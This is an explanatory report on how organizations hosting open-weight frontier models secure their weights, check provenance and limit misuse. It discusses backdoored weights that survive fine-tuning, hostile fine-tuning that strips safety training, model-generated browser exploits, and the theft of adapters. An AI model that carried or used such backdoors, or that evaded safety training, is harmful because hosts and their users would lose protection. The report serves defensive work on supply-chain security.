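# Security obligations for organizations hosting frontier-scale open weights they did not train

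## Who runs open-weight models, and what each host can control

An open-weight model is an artificial-intelligence model that anyone may download and run. The download is a file of the model's weights (or parameters), the numbers it learned in training that determine how it behaves. Anyone with the file and a large enough computer can run or change the model. The developer is the organization that trained and released the model. With a closed-weight model, the developer keeps the file private and sells access through its own service, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT and Anthropic does with Claude.

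An open-weight release includes less than an open-source one. *The State of Open Source AI* (Mozilla, 2026) compared 16 notable open releases with the Open Source Initiative's definition and found that none included the recipe for its training data. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) avoids the term "open source" because outsiders cannot rebuild a model from scratch without its data and training code. An organization that runs a model released without them therefore cannot inspect what went into it.

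The organization running an open-weight model is often not its developer. A host is any organization that runs a model it did not train, whether for customers or for its own staff, and hosting has grown quickly. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) cites figures from Vercel, whose gateway forwards requests from software applications to many models. Open-weight models handled 7% of the gateway's traffic in December 2025 and 56% in August 2026. Vercel's customers are only part of the market, but after a shift that large, companies that had no part in training the models handle a good deal of AI use.

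### Which safeguards travel with the file

Some safeguards, or measures against harmful use, are built into the weights. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, or can remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, cut hacking data before it released Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anyone who downloads the weights also gets these safeguards.

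A developer's filters, monitoring and account bans rely on software and staff separate from the model, and they operate on the developer's own service. Moonshot can inspect a request sent to its service and close the sender's account, but it never learns of the same request sent to a copy of the model on another company's machines. Developers sometimes publish a content filter with the weights, but whoever runs the model can trivially switch it off, as the UK AI Security Institute points out in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*.

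The safety measures trained into a model are not secure either. Fine-tuning, or training a released model further on new data, changes the weights and can erase its refusals. The UK AI Security Institute reports that a few dozen training examples can undo, within minutes, the fine-tuning methods that developers now use to make models resist tampering. In the institute's work with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, filtering the original training data was more than ten times as effective against hostile fine-tuning as defences that developers add after training. Özcan and colleagues describe research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training, and standard tests often missed the change.

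The protection a host inherits also depends on the model. Mistral, a French developer, measured how often several open models refused harmful requests about hacking. Its own Mistral Large 4 refused 97%, Kimi K3 94%, GLM-5.3 87% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 51%. Mistral competes with the developers of the other three, and its figures describe the models as released, not fine-tuned copies. Even so, two hosts with the same filters and staff could face different amounts of harmful output if they run different models.

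A developer can stop offering a model's weights for download, but it cannot recall copies that others already have. From then on, only the host can filter or monitor use of its copy, or ban users, and some hosts are unable to do so.

### Five hosting arrangements

A *file repository* stores model files and lets people download them. The best-known is Hugging Face, which holds more than 3 million models by Gillin's account. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro there in November. In this role Hugging Face doesn't run the models, so it is a host only in a loose sense, but most other hosts get their files from a repository.

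In *compute rental*, the customer rents machines and installs whatever model it likes. Lambda, a cloud company, publishes instructions for running Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 on its chips. In a *managed endpoint*, the host runs the model and customers send requests to it over the internet. Ten outside companies, including Fireworks, Together AI and CoreWeave, offered the older model GLM-5.1 this way, according to GMI Cloud's *Where to run GLM 5 inference in the cloud*. A *fine-tuning service* trains the model on a customer's examples and usually serves the result. The result is a derivative, which is any model made by changing another, whether by fine-tuning, merging or compressing it. In *self-hosting*, an enterprise runs its own copy on machines it owns or rents. Dell's *Kimi K3* page lists one of the company's servers as a suitable platform.

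What a host can see and do follows mostly from who controls the software on the machine.

| Arrangement | Can the host see requests? | Can it change the weights? | Can it identify users? | Can it cut off access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File repository | No, only downloads | Only its own stored copy | Downloaders, if it requires an account | Future downloads only |
| Compute rental | Not normally | Not normally | The paying customer, not the customer's users | Yes, by stopping the machines, but the customer can take the file elsewhere |
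| Managed endpoint | Yes | Yes | Account holders, not always the people behind them | Yes, at once |
| Fine-tuning service | Yes: the training examples, and requests if it serves the result | Yes, at the customer's direction | Account holders | Yes, unless the customer may download the derivative |
| Self-hosting | Yes, if the enterprise keeps logs | Yes | Yes, for its own staff | Yes, for its own users |

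"Not normally", in the row for compute rental, describes ordinary practice more than physical possibility. The company that owns a machine may have technical means of looking inside it, but customers rent machines on the understanding that it will not. The company does see the bill, the volume of network traffic and how heavily the chips are used. From these it can tell that someone is running a very large model, but not what they are asking it.

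The host of a managed endpoint sees more than other hosts, but its view is limited. Many customers are software companies, so one account may carry requests from thousands of people the host doesn't know. A know-your-customer (KYC) check, in which the host verifies who a customer is before or while serving them, covers only the account holder. Some customers also negotiate zero data retention, a contract term under which the host keeps no copy of requests and answers. An automatic filter can still stop a request as it passes through, but the host can't go back later to work out what a suspicious customer was doing.

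Closing an account also does less to restrict access to an open-weight model than to a closed one. When Anthropic closes an account, the account holder loses Claude unless they find another way into a service that Anthropic controls or licenses. When one of ten companies serving GLM-5.1 closes an account, the person can try the other nine, or download the model for free and run it on a rented machine. A host can therefore keep abusive users off its own service, but it can't stop a determined person from using the model elsewhere.

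With self-hosting, the host and the user are the same organization. An enterprise can monitor its own staff as closely as it likes, but no outsider can monitor or restrict its use of the model, except the owner of the machines if it rents them. This makes self-hosting attractive to both hospitals with confidential records and criminal groups.

### How close the open models are

How much this matters depends on what the models can do. As of December 2026, the open-weight models nearest the frontier include GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai; Moonshot's Kimi K3 and its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro; and Mistral Large 4.

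*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent measurement of the gap between open and closed models. For each open model, it counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched its score on an index built for comparisons over time. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models with 337 points, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model, was 177 days behind. The gap grows by a day each day until the next strong open release, so Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November.

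Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the average lag at four months in May 2026, and the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months in October. GLM-5.3 was the strongest open model on the hacking measure. Two government bodies tested its predecessor, GLM-5.2, released in June. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, found it similar overall to GPT-5.2, a closed model from the previous December. The UK AI Security Institute found it four to seven months behind on hacking, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models.

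The measured lag also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten on tests with private ones, which suggests that public tests overstate open models' performance. Raschka adds that closed laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. Three to seven months is a reasonable summary of the lag for the leading open models, and seven is the safer figure for hacking.

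Mistral Large 4 counts as a frontier model for coding, but less clearly for other tasks. *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026) reported that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave the preview version a score of 38, behind open models from Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Two weeks later, the same firm gave Kimi K3.1 Pro 55, compared with 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 53 for GPT-6 Astra (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Mistral trained Large 4 further before publishing the weights in late October, and reports that it now roughly ties with GLM-5.3 on an index of coding ability.

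Hacking ability matters most for a host's security. Z.ai (2026) reports in the model card *GLM-5.3* that this ability grew faster than the company expected. On CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5, against 83.8 for the closed Claude Fable 5. On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 solved only 130 of 869 tasks in the longer time budget, against 247 for Fable 5 and 293 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The ExploitGym comparison is rough because, as noze's *GLM-5.3* notes, Z.ai does not list the two closed models among those it ran itself on that test.

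In October, researchers at Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but had not yet reached users, and it produced working one-click attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each. Defenders can use the same abilities. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 while fighting off a breach of its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

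### The hardware sum

Anyone may download these models, but running one takes a machine with enough memory to hold its weights, because a chip can work quickly only on weights in its own memory. If each parameter takes one byte, a billion parameters take one gigabyte (GB). Compressing each parameter to four bits, or half a byte, halves the total but makes the model somewhat less accurate. A standard AI server holds eight chips, which gives it 640 GB of memory if each chip has 80 GB, or 1,128 GB if each has 141 GB.

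| Model | Parameters | At one byte each | At four bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 753 GB | about 377 GB |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | 1,000 GB | 500 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB |

At one byte per parameter, GLM-5.3 is therefore too big for the server with 80 GB chips but fits comfortably in the one with 141 GB chips. *Custom Model Deployment Guide* reaches the same conclusion for GLM-5.1, which is about the same size. At four bits per parameter, GLM-5.3 fits in either server. Some sources give the family 744 billion parameters, but SemiAnalysis explains that this is the developer's headline figure and that the file contains 753 billion numbers.

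Besides its weights, a running model needs memory for the text it is working on, and longer text takes more. That is why *GLM-5.3*, a guide from the makers of vLLM, a popular program for running models, puts the model on one server of 141 GB chips but calls for newer chips to use its full context of a million tokens (the small chunks of text that models read). According to the guide, only 39 billion parameters are active for any one token. This saves computation but little memory, because each token may use a different set of parameters, so all of them have to be loaded.

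Kimi K3 does not fit on either server, even at four bits. The actual file is about 1,560 GB, larger than the sum suggests, and Lambda spreads it over 16 chips. Vast.ai's listing for *Kimi K3* fits it on a single server with eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips. According to Northflank, Moonshot recommends clusters of 64 or more chips for serving many customers. Kimi K3.1 Pro needs about the same because it is Kimi K3 with more training, as Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains.

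The two Chinese models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, have different sets of possible hosts. GMI Cloud rents 141 GB chips at $2.60 an hour, so a server for GLM-5.3 costs about $21 an hour, or about $15,000 a month. A mid-sized company or a well-funded criminal group can afford that. Hosting Kimi K3 at full quality suits cloud companies and large enterprises. Most other people will use it through a managed endpoint, where the host can at least see what they ask.

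Compression keeps shrinking that difference. Vast.ai also lists versions of Kimi K3 at one and two bits per parameter, and using two bits reduces the total to about 700 GB. Volunteers and companies make such versions quickly. Eight days after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, noze found one set of compressed copies with more than 74,000 downloads. A rule that relied on machine size to limit who can host would soon stop working.

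### What security is for, and where duties come from

People use "security" here for three different aims, one of which is keeping weights secret. This is vital for the developer of a closed model, because a thief who copies the file gets the whole model without any of the filters around it. An organization that hosts published weights has no such secret to guard, except that a derivative fine-tuned on a company's own confidential records may be worth stealing.

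Another aim is keeping the model and the service intact. The host needs to know that the file is the one it meant to install, and that no intruder can get at its servers, its accounts or its customers' data. Provenance is evidence of where a model file came from and whether anyone has altered it since. It matters because an altered file may contain a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. Trusting the developer is rarely enough to establish provenance, because a host may well be running a file that neither it nor the developer made. Hugging Face lists 37 compressed versions of GLM-5.3 and three fine-tuned ones on Z.ai's model card, and NVIDIA (2026) publishes a compressed Kimi K3 intended for hosting companies.

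The remaining aim is preventing misuse by customers. A customer with a valid, paid account can ask the model to write an attack, and even perfect protection against intruders would not stop the host from serving the answer. The aims can also conflict. For example, zero data retention reduces what a thief could steal, but it also leaves investigators with less data to review.

A host's duties come from four sources, which differ in who can enforce them. One is law, which regulators or courts can enforce whether or not the host agreed to it. The EU AI Act puts most of its duties on the provider, the party that places a model or system on the EU market. A party that changes someone else's general-purpose model is a downstream modifier and may take on duties of its own.

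A licence is the set of conditions the developer attaches to the file. GLM-5.3's licence requires the very largest hosting companies to pass a security review by Z.ai, as noze reports. Licences are hard to enforce once the file is public. Özcan and colleagues cite the Chinese military's alleged use of Meta's models, which Meta's terms forbade. A contract binds a host to its customers and suppliers, who can sue if it breaks a promise about, for example, logs or access.

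Voluntary guidance, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST, carries no penalty of its own, but a customer can make it binding by writing it into a contract. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, but it exists to help developers meet their legal obligations.

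## Security frameworks for closed weights, and how much of them applies to open ones

The most detailed rules for securing AI models focus on preventing the theft of closed weights. An organization that hosts published weights doesn't need to keep them secret, but the same rules also address tampering, disloyal staff and unpatched servers, which are problems for any host. The organization can identify which controls apply to it by checking whether each one does anything besides keep the weights secret.

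### RAND's five security levels

The usual framework comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute. The report describes 38 ways of stealing weights and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level corresponds to the strongest attacker that a developer at that level should be able to keep out.

| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the attack |
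|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies, disloyal staff | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading hacking institutions, mostly state agencies, on routine operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
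| SL5 | The most capable of those institutions, on their top priorities | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

SL1 and SL2 cover what a well-run technology company does anyway: installing software updates promptly, multi-factor login, encrypted storage and monitoring for intruders. At higher levels, the controls become specific to weights. The company keeps every copy on a few closely watched systems, gives very few people access to them, runs a programme to detect disloyal staff, and hires outside experts to try to steal the weights. SL5 requires completely isolated networks and physical limits on how much data can leave them. Nevo and colleagues expected some of these measures to take years to develop.

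Limits on outgoing data work because weight files are so big. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1,560 GB. At one megabyte a second, a thief would need 18 days to copy them, which gives the defenders time to notice.

Published weights don't meet even the lowest level of this scale, because an amateur can download them. A host can still use the scale to assess who could alter the weights it serves or read its customers' data. A criminal gang has reason to try either, and so does a state if the host serves banks or government offices.

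### What developers have promised

In May 2024, Microsoft and fifteen other AI companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) grew out of them. Among other things, the signatories promised to protect proprietary and unreleased weights against hackers and insiders. This promise does not cover published weights.

Several signatories have since written policies that require stronger security once a model crosses a capability threshold, such as being able to give real help to someone building a biological weapon. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework used RAND's scale, recommending SL2 for a model that gave serious help with such weapons and SL4 for one that could fully automate AI research. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it moved to a stricter standard, ASL-3. It had more than 100 controls, including two-person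 approval for access to the weights and a cap on outgoing traffic. ASL-3 was mainly meant to stop skilled attackers without state backing, so it roughly matched SL3.

These policies bind only the companies that wrote them. Özcan and colleagues found that safety practices differ widely between developers, and that there is no commonly adopted standard for deciding when or how to release an advanced model openly.

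Frameworks for closed weights also assume that the developer controls users' access to the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adapts an earlier general framework to open models and identifies three measures in the earlier one that depend on this control: know-your-customer checks, filters on requests and answers, and oversight of where and how people deploy the model. A developer that publishes its weights loses all three. The framework concludes that efforts to reduce risk have to shift to the original training and the wider ecosystem.

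A company that runs a managed endpoint is in the same position the developer was in, and could carry out all three measures for its own customers. A company that only rents out machines could normally carry out just the first. The controls are therefore still available after an open release, but a policy that binds only the developer does not require anyone else to use them.

### The EU Code of Practice

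The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of its voluntary Code of Practice, has more legal weight than a company policy because providers can use it to meet their obligations under the AI Act. It covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most advanced ones. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The experts who chaired the drafting assumed only 5 to 15 providers would fall under these obligations, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

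Commitment 6 of the chapter, on security, requires a signatory to name the attackers it intends to withstand. These must include insiders and non-state outsiders, which puts the minimum close to RAND's SL3. An appendix lists the expected measures: keeping a register of every device and place that holds the weights, encrypting the weights, restricting and monitoring access, guarding against disloyal staff, and having outsiders test the signatory's defences.

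The commitment makes two allowances for open weights. First, a signatory has to protect a model's weights only until it publishes them for download or securely deletes them. Second, a closed model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights are already public. The reasoning is that a thief would gain nothing they couldn't get by downloading the public model.

That exemption grows with every strong open release. If the leading open models trail the closed ones by three to seven months, the commitment could stop covering a closed model well within a year of its launch. It may be hard to decide when that has happened, because models have uneven strengths. GLM-5.3, for instance, comes much closer to Claude Fable 5 at finding software flaws than at exploiting them. Stealing a closed model could therefore still do harm even if an open model ranks above it on an index.

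A developer that publishes a model's weights must still follow the rest of the chapter. Signatories carry out a full risk assessment before they place a model on the EU market, and if they find the risk unacceptable, they must reduce it and assess it again. An open model relies on this assessment for much of the protection that a closed model gets from secrecy, because the developer can't tighten access after release.

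Once the weights are published, Commitment 6 does not require anyone to protect the copies that hosts run. The chapter's recitals mention cooperation with licensees and downstream modifiers, but the commitments apply to model providers. An organization that only runs the model unchanged is not an obvious signatory, though one that changes the model may count as a provider under the Act.

### Closed weights on another company's cloud

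Hosting closed models is a closer precedent, because their developers also let other companies run them. Anthropic, for example, sells Claude through Amazon's and Google's clouds as well as its own service. The cloud company holds weights that it did not train and must not leak.

Cloud isolation provides part of the protection. Microsoft runs the models on its Azure cloud inside virtual machines, which are simulated computers isolated from one another. Azure's own services treat everything running in those machines as untrusted, which protects the cloud from the model. Customers reach the models through a programming interface, so they can send requests but can't access the weights. VPNCentral's *Microsoft says Azure AI Foundry scans high-visibility AI models for malware* also describes protections for customers against the developer. The hosted models have no live connection to the companies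 that made them, and a model that a customer has fine-tuned stays in the customer's own part of the cloud.

None of these barriers protects the developer from the cloud company itself. The developer neither hires nor screens the administrators who control the machines. An attacker who fails to get into Anthropic could try a cloud company that holds the same weights.

Before handing over the weights, the developer can require a short list of staff with access, its own control of the encryption keys, access logs, a right to audit, prompt notice of any breach, and deletion when the contract ends. Outsiders can seldom check which of these conditions a developer has obtained, because most of the large contracts are confidential. However, Anthropic's published policy in 2025 required the company to document how its models would meet the ASL-3 standard in a partner's environment as well as in its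 own. The EU Code has a similar effect, since a signatory's register must cover every place where the weights are.

Confidential computing also reduces how much a developer has to trust the cloud provider. The processor keeps a program's memory encrypted while the program runs, so the machine's owner can't read it. It also produces a signed statement, or attestation, of what software is running. The developer sends the key that decrypts the weights only to a machine whose attestation is valid and shows the expected software.

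A developer can enforce all these demands because it can refuse to supply the weights. Once it has published them, it can't withhold them, and a host can serve the model without contacting the developer. The security review in GLM-5.3's licence gives Z.ai back some of this power, but only over the very largest hosts. Other hosts that meet the licence's terms can download the weights and decide for themselves how well to secure them.

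### Which controls still make sense

RAND has also published a table of 19 controls on model weights and the threats each one counters. Sixteen counter model theft. The three exceptions are regular integrity checks, hashes and signatures to detect changes, and routine system scanning and patching. An organization that hosts published weights needs those three as much as any developer does.

A host should not discard the other sixteen measures. Fourteen of them also counter supply-chain attacks, in which someone corrupts a model, or the software around it, on the way to its users. For example, a locked server room helps prevent both theft and tampering, and the host still needs the protection against tampering when the weights are public.

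A control's value to a host therefore depends on what the control protects. Many hosts hold a public base model along with derivatives and records that belong to their customers.

| Control | For published base weights | For a customer's derivative and data |
|---|---|---|
| Caps on outgoing traffic | No purpose | Some use, but weak against small files |
| Encrypting stored files | Little purpose | Essential |
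| Limiting who can read the files | No purpose | Essential |
| Limiting who can replace or change them | Essential | Essential |
| Hashes and signatures | Essential | Essential, with a new record after each training run |
| Inventory of models in service | Shows which version is running | Also shows whose it is |
| Scanning and patching | Essential | Essential |
| Separating networks | Keeps intruders away from the serving machines | Also keeps customers away from one another's files |
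| Guards and badges | Prevent tampering and theft of chips | Also prevent theft of drives |
| Backups | Useful if the developer withdraws the model | Essential, as there may be no other copy |
| Differential privacy | No use, as training is over | Useful when fine-tuning on personal records |

Access control changes the most when the weights are open. Developers of closed models usually treat reading and changing the weights as one privilege, because both are dangerous. A host can let anyone read weights that are already public. But an employee who can swap them for a backdoored copy could affect every customer at once, so the host should guard write access as strictly as Anthropic guards Claude's weights. Requiring two people to approve a new model file takes little effort and works just as well for open weights.

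Encrypting a public model on the host's disks does not keep it secret, and an intruder who gets the key can still alter it. The host can detect any change by comparing the file's hash, a short code computed from its contents, with the one the developer published. The host should repeat the comparison whenever it loads the model, because someone may have altered the copy since the download.

Derivatives bring back the problem of theft, and in some ways make it worse. Many fine-tuning services save only an adapter, a small file of changes that the software applies to the base model as it runs. At one megabyte a second, copying Kimi K3 takes 18 days, while copying a one-gigabyte adapter takes 17 minutes. The thief can then download the base model for free. A traffic cap designed for frontier weights would therefore fail to stop the theft of adapters, which are the files most worth stealing from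 a host of open weights.

A derivative may also reveal the records used to train it, because models can memorize parts of their training data. Differential privacy, which adds a measured amount of noise during training, limits what anyone can learn about a single record. It usually makes the model somewhat less accurate, so it suits a hospital training on patient notes better than a retailer training on its product catalogue.

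### The Microsoft and NVIDIA white paper

The weight-theft frameworks barely address models that are secure but behave badly. In October 2026, Microsoft and NVIDIA published *Risk Management for Open-Weight Models in Enterprise*, which covers both security and behavior. Scovetta (2026), in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*, introduced it for Microsoft as a shared list of risks, with tests and controls for them.

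It sorts the risks into five categories: cybersecurity, data protection, content, human and AI interaction, and bias. *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (Markovic, 2026) reports that these contain 30 narrower types. Only the first two categories overlap much with RAND's concerns. The other three concern what the model outputs and how it treats people.

According to the paper, openness alone does not determine how risky a system is, and open and closed models share many risks. They differ in who supplies the controls, since a downloaded model often arrives as bare files.

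The paper therefore makes the organization that runs the model responsible for adding its own filters and monitoring for attacks and misuse. The organization also has to establish the file's provenance, preferably through a cryptographic signature, before testing how the model behaves. It can't assume that the safety training is intact, because fine-tuning, merging and compression can all weaken it.

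*Unlocking the Weights* (2026), from the law firm Cooley, warns that a company running its own open model may also lack contractual protection, with no developer to compensate it if the output infringes copyright, discriminates or is wrong. The firm recommends human review of outputs, documentation and technical checks, but this, like the white paper, is only advice.

The division of work is clearest in self-hosting, where the enterprise has to do everything. With a managed endpoint, the customer and the host could each assume the other is filtering requests. The customer should ask the host which filters it runs, whether anyone reviews their alerts, and who retests the model after an update, and preferably have the answers written into the contract.

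Hosts can also train some safety back into the weights. Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) describes tests of NVIDIA's open Nemotron models in four of the white paper's risk areas. One test used 500 dangerous requests and 500 harmless ones that looked similar. Further training cut the model's risk score on the dangerous requests from 25.8 to 15.3. It also made the model somewhat overcautious, raising its score for refusing harmless requests from 8.0% to 12.5%.

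In another test, the company asked a second Nemotron model to sort people by traits such as religion or national origin. The model declined 8% of these requests before training and 59% afterwards. It still completed nearly all the lawful versions of the same tasks. The training took 27 GPU-hours and cost about $186.

These results are encouraging, with reservations. Scale AI sells this kind of training and works with NVIDIA. The two models have 30 billion and 74 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3, and training a frontier-scale model would cost far more. The improved model still complied with about four in ten of the profiling requests, so a host would also need a filter.

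Tests are becoming available for more of the listed risks. *助力AI管控* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that on 1 December 2026 NVIDIA launched Model Risk Bench, a set of tools that builds on its work with Microsoft. Cisco contributed tools for tracing a model's origin, detecting suspicious tool use and protecting personal information. The start-up Goodfire is developing a monitor that looks for signs of harmful intent in a model's internal activity. This method requires access to the weights, so it suits hosts of open models. Some of the risks had no public test until Scale AI built one, according to *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026). A host following the white paper in October therefore could not have measured every risk it lists.

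### The Weight Custody Manifest

The Weight Custody Manifest is an open standard meant to keep control of weights after they leave the developer's servers. OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, released it in September 2026 as a preview for software developers. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains how it works.

The owner of the weights encrypts them and signs a list of conditions that a machine must meet. To run the model, the machine's software requests a single-use challenge from a key broker, a separate service that holds the decryption key. The processor returns an attestation that ties together the challenge, a measurement of the running software and a key for secure delivery. The AI chip also provides an attestation if the conditions require it. The broker checks that the signatures are valid, that the evidence is fresh and that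 nobody has revoked the certificates. It sends the decryption key only if every check passes, and in a form that only that software can open. The owner can withdraw access later if conditions change.

According to OPAQUE's Imran Siddique, "WCM protects the model from the customer." That is useful to a closed-weight developer whose customers insist on running the model on their own infrastructure, such as a government that wants it kept inside the country. It could also help an enterprise that has fine-tuned an open model on confidential records and wants to run the derivative on rented machines. In that case, the enterprise owns the weights and needs to protect them from the cloud company.

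The standard is almost useless for a published base model, because anyone who fails the check can download an unencrypted copy elsewhere. A developer could release a new model only in encrypted form, but that model would not be open-weight in the usual sense.

The public evidence for the standard is also thin. OPAQUE reports that it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 chip and on AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. The public demonstration instead runs the broker and the protected software together in one ordinary program, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 accompanying tests use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the AI chip. Passing them shows that the code follows its own rules, but anyone who plans to depend on the standard has to test it separately on the machines they will use.

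Even on real hardware, the broker can't tell whether an attacker has extracted the signing key from the chip. Researchers have documented physical attacks on confidential-computing chips, and OPAQUE acknowledges them. This weakness matters most in the case the standard was designed for, where a customer runs the model on its own premises and has physical access to the machine.

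## Checking a model before it is put into service

A host of an open model has to trust a file that someone else made. Suppose a cloud company wants to offer GLM-5.3 in compressed form to use fewer chips. Besides Z.ai's original, it can choose from dozens of compressed copies made by volunteers and other companies, and it has to find out which are safe to run.

A careful host finds the original publisher, compares file hashes, verifies a signature, scans the files for executable code, records the model's lineage, tests its behaviour and only then approves it. This sequence comes from voluntary guidance and ordinary software practice. Each step covers something the others miss, but a host can easily mistake passing any one of them for a guarantee of safety.

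### Publisher, hash and signature

The host starts at the developer's own website and follows its link to the model repository, because anyone can open an account on the repository site under a similar name. For a compressed or fine-tuned copy, the host has to identify both the developer of the base model and whoever changed it. Download counts are a poor substitute for these checks. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study of backdoors, advises users to prefer official, traceable releases and warns that popularity is not evidence of safety. Identifying the publisher does not confirm that the file came from them.

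The host compares the model file's hash with the published one. A match shows that the file didn't change during the download, but not who made it. An attacker who takes over the publisher's account can post an altered model along with its correct hash, and every download will match. A host can reduce this risk by getting the hash from a second place, such as the developer's website, so that an attacker would have to break into both.

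Hashes also can't show that a derivative model came from a particular original. Compression changes nearly all the weights, so the hash of a compressed GLM-5.3 will never match the one Z.ai published. The cloud company can trust whoever made the compressed copy, or it can download Z.ai's original, check it against the published hash, and compress it itself. The second option takes more work but avoids relying on an unknown third party.

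A signature adds evidence of who approved the file. The publisher combines the file's hash with a private key, and anyone can check the result with the matching public key. Someone who steals only the publisher's repository password can't produce a valid signature if the publisher keeps the key elsewhere. *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, recommends signing every saved version of a model during training and verifying it before the next stage. It warns that an insider could otherwise alter stored weights unnoticed.

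Even when a signature is valid, an unauthorized person may hold the signing key, or the publisher may have signed a model that already contained a backdoor. Zeng and colleagues write that provenance establishes who signed a file and whether it has changed, but not whether it is safe. Many models have no signature. Markovic reports that the Microsoft and NVIDIA white paper recommends recording an unsigned file's integrity as an open risk. The host may still use the model, but whoever approves it will know that its integrity is unconfirmed.

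### Code hidden in the files

A model download can contain software as well as weights. Files in some formats can run code as soon as a program opens them, and some models come with their own scripts. Microsoft explains that an attacker can put malware in a model's files or metadata, so that loading the model runs the attacker's code on the host's machine. The host should therefore scan the files before loading them, and first load the model on an isolated machine that holds no passwords or customer data.

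Choosing a safer file format removes much of the risk that loading a model will run malicious code. Safetensors, a common format for open weights, stores only the numbers and a description of their layout. The host still has to scan any scripts that come with the file and the software that will run the model.

A clean scan means that the scanner found no malicious code of a kind it recognizes. It does not rule out a backdoor in the weights, because the numbers that make up a backdoor look like all the others. A backdoored model may output a harmful command, but the file does not contain that command, because the model generates it only when it runs.

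### Recording the lineage

The host then records which earlier models the model was derived from, because further training doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study by Cisco and the start-up VAIL, cites research in which deliberately built backdoors survived fine-tuning, and other research in which they passed to a second model trained on the first one's outputs. A model from a new publisher may therefore have inherited problems from an older one.

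They distinguish six kinds of information about a model's supply chain:

- who developed, released and distributed it
- which earlier weights it descends from, and through what changes
- where its training data came from
- which other models produced data, labels or feedback for its training
- who hosts it, updates it or otherwise controls it now
- which other models it resembles in behaviour

A host can seldom fill in the whole list. For the compressed GLM-5.3, it could record Z.ai's release and its hash, the compression tool and settings, who ran the tool, and the hash of the result, but most of the training data would remain unknown. The gaps are worth recording too, because if someone later discovers a problem with a dataset or base model, the host will need its records to see which services are affected.

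If the publisher's account of a model's ancestry is missing or false, the host could try to infer the ancestry from the model itself. Chang and colleagues tested how well this works on NVIDIA's Nemotron models. NVIDIA built some of these on weights from Alibaba's Qwen models, some on Meta's Llama and some on its own, and it documents which weights each model started from. If ancestry remains detectable after further training, the Qwen-based models should still resemble Qwen.

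Cisco's tool measured the similarity of 184 models by comparing their weights, and VAIL's measured the similarity of 1,159 models by comparing their responses to fixed inputs. For each Nemotron model, the researchers listed the models most similar to it and counted how many were Qwen models.

| Ancestry of the Nemotron models | Qwen share of neighbours, by weights | Qwen share of neighbours, by behaviour |
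|---|---|---|
| Qwen weights | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| NVIDIA's own weights | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama weights | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| Share expected by chance | 12.0% | 14.9% |

Qwen models were 1.74 times as common as expected by chance among the neighbours of the Qwen-based models when the team compared weights, and 1.89 times as common when it compared behaviour. Both methods put the three groups in the right order, and a statistical test showed that this was very unlikely to be luck. So ancestry leaves a detectable trace after further training and a change of publisher.

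The trace is too faint to identify a single model's parent, though. Of the 15 neighbours Cisco's tool examined for each model, between one and five were Qwen models, whether the model was built on Qwen or on NVIDIA's own weights. A host with a single undocumented file could not have used this count to tell which group it belonged to. Behaviour is also ambiguous evidence, because NVIDIA generated some of its training data with Qwen models, which could make a model resemble Qwen without sharing any of its weights.

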